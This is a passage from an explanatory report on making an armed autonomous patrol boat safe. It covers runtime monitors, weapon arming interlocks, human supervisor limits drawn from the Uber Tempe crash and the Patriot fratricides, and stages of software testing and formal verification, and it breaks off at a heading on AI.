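The last row assumes that the engine's reverse thrust stays the same, so deceleration falls to 1 metre per second squared. A monitor tuned on an empty boat with good sensors and a fast link could act about 100 metres too late in worse conditions.

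Adding a large margin everywhere would make the boat hard to use. In a channel 300 metres wide, a crude monitor that kept the boat 144 metres from both edges would leave a strip 12 metres wide, and the 158-metre margin would leave no room at all. The monitor can leave more room by considering only the boat's speed towards the edge, but it then has to allow for a sudden turn, which makes it more complicated. The Department of Defense describes defining such a boundary and checking it in real time as a significant challenge.

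Swimmers are harder to protect than a line on a chart because their positions aren't known in advance. The boat's sensors detect a swimmer at 100 metres at best, which is less than the 144 metres the monitor needs at full speed. The monitor would therefore have to limit the boat's speed before anyone is detected. With a safety margin of 10 metres, the limit is about 13.7 metres per second (27 knots). If spray cuts the detection distance to 30 metres, the limit falls to about 5.3 metres per second. Both limits are well below the 18 and 8 metres per second that the main software's own requirement would allow in the same conditions.

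### The record in the air

The best operational evidence for this kind of safeguard comes from the F-16 fighter. Its pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground after losing consciousness in a hard turn or losing track of which way is up. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that these crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override the system but doesn't have to do anything for it to work. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a student pilot who blacked out on a training flight and regained consciousness as the system was levelling the wings.

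Lockheed Martin, which helped develop Auto GCAS, says the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014 and is installed on more than 600 US Air Force F-16s. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2 December 2026) reported that the head of the company's Israeli branch said the system had saved at least that many pilots and aircraft, and announced that Israel's F-16s would get it. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy also plans to install it on Super Hornets and Growlers.

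That is about one aircraft saved a year. The saves are impressive because several of these pilots probably could not have saved themselves, but the count leaves out how many aircraft crashed despite the system and how often it pulled up needlessly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of such fatal crashes. The number of saves alone can't confirm this claim about the system's capability.

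Monitoring a drone boat would also be harder than what Auto GCAS does, which is to keep an aircraft from hitting fixed, fully mapped terrain by pulling up, a manoeuvre that is almost always safe. The boat's monitor would have to work in a harbour full of moving vessels, and it would back up unproven software instead of a trained pilot who rarely needs it.

Auto GCAS takes over completely, but newer systems can intervene more gradually. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre. It repeatedly simulates the manoeuvre over the next *T* seconds and calculates two margins. *L* is how close the aircraft would come to any limit during that time, and *B* measures whether it would end in a condition that the backup controller could maintain indefinitely. The overall margin, *S*, is the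 smaller of the two. While *S* is positive, the backup manoeuvre would still keep the aircraft safe.

The monitor then gives the backup manoeuvre a weight *λ*, and the pilot's command gets the rest:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command, where *λ* = e^(−*βS*)

The constant *β* determines how early the backup begins to influence control. If engineers used the method on the drone boat with *S* in metres and *β* set to 0.05, the backup's weight would be under 1% with 100 metres to spare, 37% at 20 metres and 100% at zero. The backup would barely interfere with the main software in open water but would prevent it from pushing the boat past the limit, provided the simulation matched the real boat.

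Singletary and colleagues tested the method on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in five flights in September 2024. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. In one test the pilot tried to climb above a limit of 22,700 feet and then descend below a limit of 18,700 feet. The system passed all 14 test points, although the measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft's response lagged slightly behind the command. Engineers could allow for this lag by setting the software's limit slightly inside the real one.

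These flights are good evidence that the method works on a fast, full-sized aircraft when a pilot is trying to defeat it. But the calculation treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind, and a pilot trying to break one known limit at a time may not cause the same problems as faulty software. An AI pilot can also fly the X-62, but none did in these tests.

### Keeping the safeguard separate

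The monitor is of little use if the main software can overwrite its memory, take all its processing time or change its limits. Code isolation prevents this by separating safety-critical software from all other software. In an example from the US Department of Defense, a ground vehicle's stability checks run as separate software on a different processor from the unpredictable navigation program.

For the drone boat, the monitor should have its own processor and power supply, and the main software should have no way to write to it. The throttle command should also pass through the monitor's hardware before it reaches the engine. Otherwise the main software might be able to bypass the monitor.

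Isolation can also make testing cheaper. If developers improve the software that identifies buoys, they have to retest it, but they don't have to repeat every test of the monitor. The Department of Defense expects this to speed up most software changes. However, the programme has to pay for the separation at the start, and the system has to be modular enough to divide.

Some designs also hold the monitor to stricter development standards than the software it supervises. Aviation grades these standards by design assurance level, from A (the strictest) to E. In *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026), the safety monitor runs on separate hardware at level B, while the basic flight software is at level C and the software that coordinates the swarm is at level D. The extra hardware adds weight and needs space and power, so the design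 is for drones over 10 kilograms.

The same proposal criticises ASTM F3269 for providing no way to tell the rest of a swarm why a monitor has taken over. In its design, the monitor reports the fault and the other drones change their plans. Such reports could also help the supervisor's four boats, because if a monitor stops one boat over an error in the chart, the other three boats are probably using the same chart.

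### Arming and firing the gun

Runtime assurance can slow a boat down, but no fallback can recall a round, so a safeguard for the gun has to work before the gun fires. Designers of explosive weapons have long dealt with this problem. A fuze sets off the explosive in a shell or bomb. The US fuze safety standard, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent safety features that respond to different physical conditions. In an artillery shell, one feature might release under the shock of firing and another when the shell spins. If someone drops the shell on a hard floor, the impact may resemble the shock of firing but not the spin.

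The US Department of Defense applied similar rules to whole uncrewed weapons in its 2021 precepts. At least two independent features should each be able to prevent an unwanted shot, and AI should not be able to bypass the safety features for arming. The firing circuit should have no power until someone intends to use it, so that a short circuit can't fire the weapon. Arming and firing should require separate messages in the right order, each triggered by a separate action, and they should not both come from the weapon's own platform.

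On the drone boat, these rules might lead to the following chain:

- Just before the patrol, a mechanic inserts a plug that completes the firing circuit. Until then there is a physical gap in the circuit, whatever the software commands.
- The monitor connects power to the firing circuit only when the boat is inside its patrol area.
- The supervisor sends an arming message with the boat's own identifier, so that it can't arm one of the other three boats by mistake. The permission expires after two minutes.
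- A switch on the gun mount breaks the circuit whenever the barrel points outside its permitted arc.
- The gun fires only if a separate firing message arrives after the arming message and every earlier condition still holds.

A programme that let the boat choose and attack targets without a radio link would have to pre-authorise the attacks or depart from this guidance. The guidance also recommends an expiry time for any target that a person has approved in advance.

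Software, a mechanical stop or both can keep a boat's gun within its permitted arc. The US Department of Defense mentions a platform that had the wrong no-fire area in its software and fired into itself. A steel stop doesn't depend on anyone entering the right data, but it moves with the boat, so it can't keep the barrel from pointing at a ferry across the harbour. Software still has to protect everything that isn't attached to the boat.

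On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatlha, South Africa, a 35-millimetre Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired along the line of neighbouring guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring more than a dozen. Early press reports suspected a computer fault, while a military inquiry later blamed a mechanical failure. The cause remains disputed, so the accident is weak evidence about the dangers of software. It is better evidence for fitting a strong physical stop that limits where a gun can point, since the stop could help with either kind of fault as long as the fault didn't also break it.

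Two safety features provide much less protection if the same event can disable both. Suppose each fails to block an unwanted shot once in 1,000 times. If the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in a million times. But if both features use a connector that salt water can short-circuit, and a short circuit disables them once in 10,000 times, they fail together about a hundred times as often. A third feature that used the same connector would hardly improve this rate. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several units fail at once because they share a fault.

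### What a monitor cannot measure

Haugh and colleagues wrote in 2018 that monitoring during operation would have to cover a system's decisions as well as its physical limits. Decisions are much harder to monitor, because sensors can measure speed and position but not whether the person steering an approaching boat is a civilian. To check the main software's classification, the monitor would have to interpret the same images, perhaps with a second neural network, and would then no longer be small or easy to verify.

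The monitor can enforce simpler rules that make some wrongful attacks impossible. It might keep the gun disarmed within 500 metres of the beach, prevent it from firing at anything slower than 20 knots and limit each burst to ten rounds. These rules are useful, and engineers can test them. But a fishing crew racing home ahead of a storm could be outside the beach zone and above 20 knots, and the rules would then allow the boat to fire at them. A runtime monitor therefore offers little assurance that an engagement decision is right.

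### Shared sensors and deliberate deception

A monitor on separate hardware can still use the same information as the main software. If both use satellite positioning, an attacker who sends false signals could shift a boat's apparent position by 200 metres. The main software could then steer the boat into a swimming area while the monitor's calculation showed it safely outside.

A radar measurement of the distance to a fixed buoy, or a depth reading to compare with the chart, would help the monitor more than a second receiver of the same type. A second receiver would add little, because the false signals would affect both. If the radar or depth reading differed by more than a few metres from the value expected at the reported position, the monitor could treat its position as unknown and slow the boat down. This requires extra sensors, and the more thoroughly the monitor checks them, the larger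 it becomes.

An attacker can also exploit a safeguard that works perfectly. Haugh and colleagues warned that illusions of nearby objects could repeatedly trigger an uncrewed aircraft's collision avoidance, and that this might be much more effective than deceiving a human pilot. Similarly, someone might repeatedly stop the drone boat by putting cheap floats in its path. A captain would probably notice the trick after the second float, but a simple monitor would stop the boat every time. Making the monitor ignore suspicious obstacles would require the kind of judgement that engineers deliberately left out of it.

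### When stopping is dangerous or the fallback fails

After an F-16's pull-up manoeuvre, the aircraft is still flying and there is plenty of time to decide what to do next. A boat may have no equally safe condition. The US Department of Defense gives the example of an uncrewed sea craft whose steering cable snapped. The craft switched to its planned safe state, which in practice meant spinning in circles until it ran out of fuel. The department suggests that a remote shut-off switch could have been an alternative. But stopping the engine has its own problems, as when the US test boats idled and drifted in May 2025.

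A better fallback would depend on what still works as well as on where the boat is. If the engine failed in a shipping channel, the boat couldn't move to a waiting area, but it could drop an anchor, turn on warning lights and broadcast its position. Each option adds code and another case to test, so designers have to choose between a simple fallback and one that suits the situation.

A fallback also depends on the components that carry out its commands. A controller that commands a slow turn cannot turn the vehicle if the steering cable has snapped, and a fault in basic flight software, such as the one behind the 2026 crash of the YFQ-42A drone fighter, can prevent any recovery manoeuvre that relies on that software from working. Engineers therefore need to check every component that carries the fallback's commands, through to the rudder or jet.

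Field tests of small drones show that this is a practical concern. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* identified seven types of failure in how a drone's software switched between modes. The development team had found only one of them in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. In outdoor tests meant to reproduce the failures, a hovering drone ignored a command to land. In another test, a drone ignored both a request to return to its launch point and the failsafe that was supposed to accompany it. Not every failure appeared in the real aircraft, but those that did affected commands people would use in an emergency.

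### Needless interventions

Larger margins make the monitor step in more often when nothing is wrong. Suppose the main software endangers someone once every 1,000 hours, and spray or passing birds trigger the monitor once every 10 hours. The supervisor will see about 100 needless stops for every necessary one. Each stop might leave the boat motionless while a smuggler escapes, and the crew might soon want to switch the monitor off.

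Some experimental evidence supports this worry, though the effect seems to be weaker than operators switching everything off. *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation* describes an experiment in which US Air Force pilots flew a realistic F-16 simulator with a missile warning sensor that had two levels of automation and three false-alarm rates. As false alarms increased, the pilots trusted the sensor less and preferred a lower level of automation. Even those who expressed little trust still preferred some automation to turning the system off. Pilots might be less patient with a monitor that takes control, because it is more disruptive than a sensor that gives warnings.

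The Auto GCAS designers treated needless pull-ups as a central problem. The system waits until the last moment, when an alert pilot would already have acted, and its manoeuvre resembles what the pilot would have done. Test pilots' trust in it depended partly on these choices. The drone boat's designers could follow the same approach by using precise sensors to reduce the margins, slowing the boat before stopping it, and recording every intervention so that engineers can find the cause.

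They also have to decide who may override the monitor. An F-16 pilot can feel the aircraft pull up and see whether there is a hill ahead. The drone boat has nobody aboard to make that check, and the supervisor sees only a summary from each of four boats. A reasonable compromise would be to let the supervisor relax one limit for a few minutes, for example to reach a sinking vessel inside the swimming area, while the gun's interlocks and all other limits stay in force.

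## How well a human supervisor works as a backup

Many programmes that take a person out of routine control keep a supervisor nearby with a stop button. For the drone boat, the supervisor is ashore. A safety case can count her as a safeguard only if someone has estimated how often she would prevent an accident. That depends on how fast she can act and whether she is paying attention when something goes wrong during a long watch.

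### How long it takes to step in

Before the boat stops, the supervisor has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and press the button, and then the boat has to respond. The earlier examples allow three seconds for her part, which is reasonable if she is alert and already looking at the right screen. The video reaches her slightly late and her command takes time to travel back, so the table below adds a second for the radio link and the engine. With four boats, the table assumes she looks at each screen for five seconds in turn.

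| Step | Seconds with one boat | Seconds with four boats |
|---|---|---|
| Getting back to the right screen | 0 | 0 to 15 |
| Noticing the swimmer | 1 | 1 |
| Understanding that the boat is not slowing down | 1 | 1 |
| Deciding to stop it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pressing the button for that boat | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Radio link and start of braking | 1 | 1 |
| Total before the boat starts to slow | 4 | 4 to 19 |

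A boat travelling at 18 metres per second will hit a swimmer 100 metres ahead in 5.6 seconds. It needs 81 metres to stop, so it has to start braking within about one second. A supervisor watching only that boat starts braking three seconds too late, and the boat is still doing 14.6 metres per second (28 knots) when it hits the swimmer. If the supervisor is watching four boats and is looking at another screen when the swimmer appears, she will, on average, get back to the right screen after the collision.

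At 8 metres per second, the supervisor has a real chance of stopping the boat in time. It has to start braking within about nine seconds to stop 10 metres short of the swimmer. A four-second response is well within that limit, but if she were supervising four boats, she would meet it only about half the time.

Most measurements of how people take over control come from research on self-driving cars that sometimes hand control back to the driver. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of this research, cites 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose drivers averaged between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Another analysis covered 520 cases from the literature and found an overall mean of 2.72 seconds, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Three seconds is therefore plausible for a typical response, but a safeguard also has to work when the response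 is slow.

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes an average of 2.72 seconds as the generally accepted minimum for regaining control safely, although many drivers must need longer. In its own road tests, when two cars reached the limits of their steering systems, they signaled the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving the lane.

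Experimenters usually give people more time than that. Drivers in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* had five seconds between the takeover request and the critical event. Those in *Highly automated driving*, who could read a text while the car drove, had eight. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, which studied drivers waking from sleep, the warnings lasted 30 seconds, and then the car stopped itself.

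All three of these designs also begin with an alarm, so they are likely to overstate how well a supervisor would perform with the drone boat. An alarm sounds when the machine detects that it needs help. If the boat's software has mistaken the swimmer for a buoy, no alarm will sound, and the supervisor has to find the error herself. People can spot errors quickly when they expect them. In *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving*, average reactions to a visible driving error ranged from 0.44 to 2.07 seconds. But each group had only six people, and the errors appeared within six seconds of the start of each scenario, too soon for boredom to affect the results.

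### Watching for something that rarely happens

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set out the basic problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to watch the automation and handle whatever the designers couldn't automate. People are bad at watching a machine that hardly ever fails. They also get out of practice at the job, so their skills have declined by the time they have to take over. If a computer has the job because it decides faster than a person can, the person can't check its decisions in time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

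Experiments in the 1940s gave good evidence that people become less reliable at monitoring over time. Norman Mackworth, who wanted to know why British radar operators missed submarines, had people watch a pointer move in steps around a blank dial for two hours and respond whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and over 25% after that.

Automation adds another difficulty, which researchers call complacency. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers did a tracking task and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system handled engine faults. The volunteers had to catch the faults it missed. They caught about a third when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four fifths when it kept changing. When monitoring the engine was their only task, they caught nearly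 all of them. So people can monitor automation well for a while, but they do much worse when it seems steady and they have other work, as someone supervising four boats does.

As a rough calculation, suppose the boat's software endangers someone once in 1,000 hours, and the supervisor catches three out of four of the events she has time to catch. If she supervises one boat travelling at 8 metres per second, it has an accident about once in 4,000 hours. If she supervises four, she reaches the right screen in time only half the time, and each boat has an accident about once in 1,600 hours. In the earlier example with a captain aboard, the boat had an accident once in 100,000 hours. These inputs are invented, but they would have to be very wrong for the supervisor to be as effective a backup as the captain.

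### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

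| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
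| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane, so the software planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, but the software held back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its operators to expect them.

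When the software did recognise an emergency, it suppressed hard braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The delay was supposed to let the software check the hazard and the operator take over, but she got no alert when it began. If the car could no longer avoid a collision after that second, the software would not brake hard to make the impact less severe.

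The Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber's design disabled it whenever the car drove itself. Uber did this because the Volvo system used the same radar frequencies as Uber's equipment, and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

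That left the operator as the only backup, and her phone was streaming a television show. She had put the phone at the bottom of the centre console and had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and up one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour, and braked only after the impact.

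According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. This seems right, but the takeover times above suggest there would have been little time to spare. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* suggests that watching videos delays takeovers less than more demanding tasks do, though researchers disagree. A smaller delay would not have helped in Tempe, because the only alert came too late.

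The operator had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Around five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. The checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

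When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored the driver's gaze in real time, kept Volvo's automatic braking on and removed the one-second delay. It also cut the maximum speed to 25 miles per hour, which gave everyone more time to react.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are much easier to make.

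On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both men aboard. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircrew didn't know about. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had little outside information about nearby aircraft.

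In this case a crew did decide to fire. But the system had indicated that a missile was coming straight at them, and the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules. The British inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

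It is unclear how long the Patriot crew could have waited before firing on the Tornado. The British inquiry put the time at about a minute, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, put it at less than ten seconds. With a minute and a good link to headquarters, the crew could have asked about the track, but with less than ten seconds, probably only a better classification would have saved the Tornado.

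Commanders then tried to get a second look at each target by keeping the launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track, according to Hawley. The officer directing the batteries ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which he had forgotten or didn't know, so the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor used its own seeker to find a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

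Central Command's account differs on whether anyone meant to fire. According to its summary, quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and the centre ordered the launch. Each report of a missile made the other operators more confident. They treated the reports as independent confirmation, although similar radars and software had produced them.

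US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the campaign. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two (18%) hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the missile defence a substantial success and noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. Patriot therefore shot down about one in every 20,000 friendly flights. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even rare misclassifications can account for a large share of engagements.

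Before the war, operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Hawley reports that developers assumed operators would compensate for these errors, and that nobody tested the assumption. Operator training didn't cover the problem, and an army inquiry later criticised the training for relying on "rote drills". Friendly shootdowns were still far too common in a later test of software meant to fix the faults.

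### An essential barrier, or someone to blame

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues for keeping a person involved because someone who has to approve each attack is a "natural fail-safe" who can halt a faulty weapon before it does more damage. Without that person, the weapon might go on attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and others of the same type might fail in the same way.

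This argument supports requiring approval more than it supports supervision. If the person who must approve each shot falls asleep, the gun doesn't fire, but if the person can only veto shots, it does. Scharre accepts that a supervisor will act only after some delay, and that the damage depends on what the machine can do in the meantime. The Tornado case also shows that approval provides little protection when the approver's only information comes from the machine.

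A slow supervisor can still prevent a good deal of harm. If one drone boat hits a swimmer because of a software fault, she can stop the other three before they do the same. She can call a boat home when fog is forecast, or ask why it has been circling a buoy for ten minutes. After the Patriot accidents, the Defense Science Board called for more operator control, and after the Tempe accident, the NTSB welcomed the return of the second person to Uber's cars.

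Critics reply that the supervisor often serves mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb responsibility for an accident as the front of a car absorbs an impact. In the Tempe case, prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. When the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the US Navy initially blamed the crew. Later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software, as *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts.

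In Hawley's experience, officials consider the requirement for "positive human control" met when there is little more than "a warm body" at the console. He describes a system with a poorly trained crew as fully automated in practice, and he thinks it is often unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably. An army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the army had trained them to do. Central Command eventually said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

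Accident reports can't show that supervision is useless, because they leave out the times when a supervisor prevented harm, just as they do for captains and drivers. But the critics are right about how programmes use supervision, since a supervisor can be useful and still deserve almost no credit against fast hazards. If the drone boat's safety case relies on the supervisor to save a swimmer when the boat is travelling at 35 knots, the safety case is wrong, and disciplining her after an accident would not correct it.

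### What a supervisor needs

Time is the easiest thing to provide, because the programme can limit the boat's speed. With the same figures and a 10-metre margin, a supervisor with one boat has enough time at speeds up to 12.6 metres per second (24 knots). With two boats the limit is about 8 metres per second, and with four it is 4.5. If the boats patrol at 8 metres per second, she can therefore back up two but not four.

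Other methods would assign the supervisor more boats. In the early 2000s, Michael Goodrich, Dan Olsen and colleagues at Brigham Young University developed a measure called fan-out, which estimates how many robots one person can run. It divides the time a robot can work unattended by the time each interaction takes, and adds one. If a boat can run unattended for three minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, fan-out is seven boats. That may be a sensible number for assigning patrol areas, but it doesn't account for a swimmer who appears on the screen that the supervisor isn't watching.

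The supervisor of an autonomous boat needs information that doesn't come from the boat's own software. A camera or radar on the harbour wall could show her a swimmer that the software had classified as a buoy. Raw video from the boat would help too, though glare could hide the swimmer from both her and the software.

The supervisor's authority and the effect of her commands both have to be clear. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The Gettysburg was fully crewed, and a supervisor on her own may hesitate longer if a needless stop could ruin a mission and she has to justify it afterwards. The "ready"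 order in 2003 shows the danger of a command whose effect is unclear, so the stop button should do the same thing in every mode, and the screen should clearly show which mode each boat is in.

Practice has to include failures. Hawley recommends training on hard cases that teach crews when to distrust the system, and warns that it is difficult to simulate the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene. The programme could also insert simulated hazards into ordinary watches, as airport security does with images of weapons in X-rayed bags. This would give the supervisor something to find and measure how often she finds it. Mackworth's results suggest changing supervisors about every half hour, which is expensive. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift.

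The supervisor can act as a backup only while the boat's radio link works, and an enemy who can jam the link will do so when she is most needed. The safety case therefore cannot rely on her when the link is down. Either the boat's other safeguards must be good enough without her, or the boat must go to a safe state when it loses contact.

The Department of Defense acknowledges that its models and measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature. A programme therefore has to measure how well its own supervisors perform. Ideally, it would test the kind of people who will do the job, without warning, some hours into a normal watch and with the usual number of boats.

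## Finding faults before the first live run

A supervisor will miss some software faults, so the drone boat's engineers need to remove as many as they can before the boat first drives itself. Most of this work takes much less effort at a desk. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran 1,294 versions of one scenario for a self-driving car in a simulator. Setting up the same scenario on a test track then took eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes.

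The work can go through five stages, each more realistic than the one before:

| Stage | Faults it finds | Faults it misses | What must be true before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review and static analysis | Coding errors, such as a counter that overflows | Correct code for a wrong requirement, and most faults in neural networks | Engineers have fixed or explained every serious warning in the safety functions |
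| Formal verification | Any violation of a stated rule, however rare | Broken sensors, and dangers that no rule covers | The proofs apply to the current version, and a reviewer has accepted their assumptions |
| Simulation | Bad decisions in unusual combinations of events | Anything the simulator leaves out | New searches find no serious failures, and real measurements support the simulator |
| Real software and hardware in a simulated world | Slow responses, full memory and mismatched messages | The effects of real glare, spray and vibration | The longest measured delay is within the limit that the stopping distances assume |
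| Surrogate vehicle | Sensor and radio problems in real conditions | Faults that depend on the real boat's weight, speed or gun | The surrogate behaves as the simulator predicted, and its stop controls work |

When engineers find a fault on the surrogate, they fix the code and put the new version through the earlier stages again. Automating those stages makes it practical to repeat them after every change.

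### Reading the code

Engineers read each other's work in a code review, while static analysis uses a program to examine the code without running it. According to the Department of Defense, static analysis can reveal deadlocks, in which two processes each wait for the other, and race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two events happens first. It could also have flagged the Therac-25's one-byte counter.

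A careful reader can catch errors in code that looks valid. For example, a boat's planning program might send a speed of 18 in metres per second to an engine program that expects knots. Each program could pass its own checks, but the boat would travel at about half the intended speed. Neither careful reading nor these checks help much if the requirement itself is wrong.

### Proving that a turning gun cannot fire

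A test covers only the cases someone tries, while formal verification proves mathematically that software obeys a stated rule in every case its model includes. Haugh and colleagues give the example of a rule that a weapon cannot fire while its turret is rotating.

Suppose the drone boat's program checks the turret's speed when a fire command arrives and closes the firing circuit if the speed is zero. This seems safe, but events could happen in this order:

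1. A fire command arrives, and the program reads a turret speed of zero.
2. An aiming command arrives, and the turret starts to turn.
3. The program closes the firing circuit, and the gun fires while the turret is turning.

If the first and third steps are five milliseconds apart and aiming commands arrive every ten seconds on average, a command will arrive between those steps about once in 2,000 shots. A hundred test shots would probably not reveal the fault. A model checker would find it because it explores every possible order of events in a simplified model of the program. It would then print the sequence that breaks the rule.

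To correct the program, the engineers can make it lock the turret before checking the speed and keep the turret locked until the firing circuit is open again. They then have to prove that whenever the circuit is closed, the turret is locked and still. This is true when the program starts, because the circuit is open. If every step the program can take keeps it true, then it is always true, whatever order the commands arrive in. Engineers call such a statement an invariant.

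Formal verification becomes much harder as programs grow. Each extra on/off variable doubles the number of possible states, so 30 variables give about a billion states, and 300 give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Tools can avoid checking every state separately, but large proofs still take a lot of work. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) reports that verifying seL4, a small operating-system core, took 22 person-years. The proofs for CompCert, a program that translates code into machine instructions, took six person-years and were eight times as long as the program.

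That effort can be worthwhile for a small, critical part. In a US research programme in the 2010s, engineers used seL4 to separate the parts of an uncrewed helicopter's computer. Professional hackers who began with control of one part could not reach the flight controls.

A proof is also limited in scope. Nobody can write a precise mathematical rule for every way of mistaking a civilian for an attacker. Even the turret rule covers only the turret's movement relative to the boat. If the boat is turning at 20 degrees per second, the barrel swings 2 degrees in a tenth of a second, which moves the aim by about 10 metres at a range of 300 metres. The gun can fire during that swing without breaking the rule. Enforcing the rule also prevents the turret from following a moving target while the gun is firing.

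Any change to the software may invalidate a proof. If an upgrade adds a command that makes the turret follow a target, the old proof doesn't cover that command, and the engineers have to redo the proof. Fewer upgrades will affect the firing program if it is kept small and separate.

### What AI has changed

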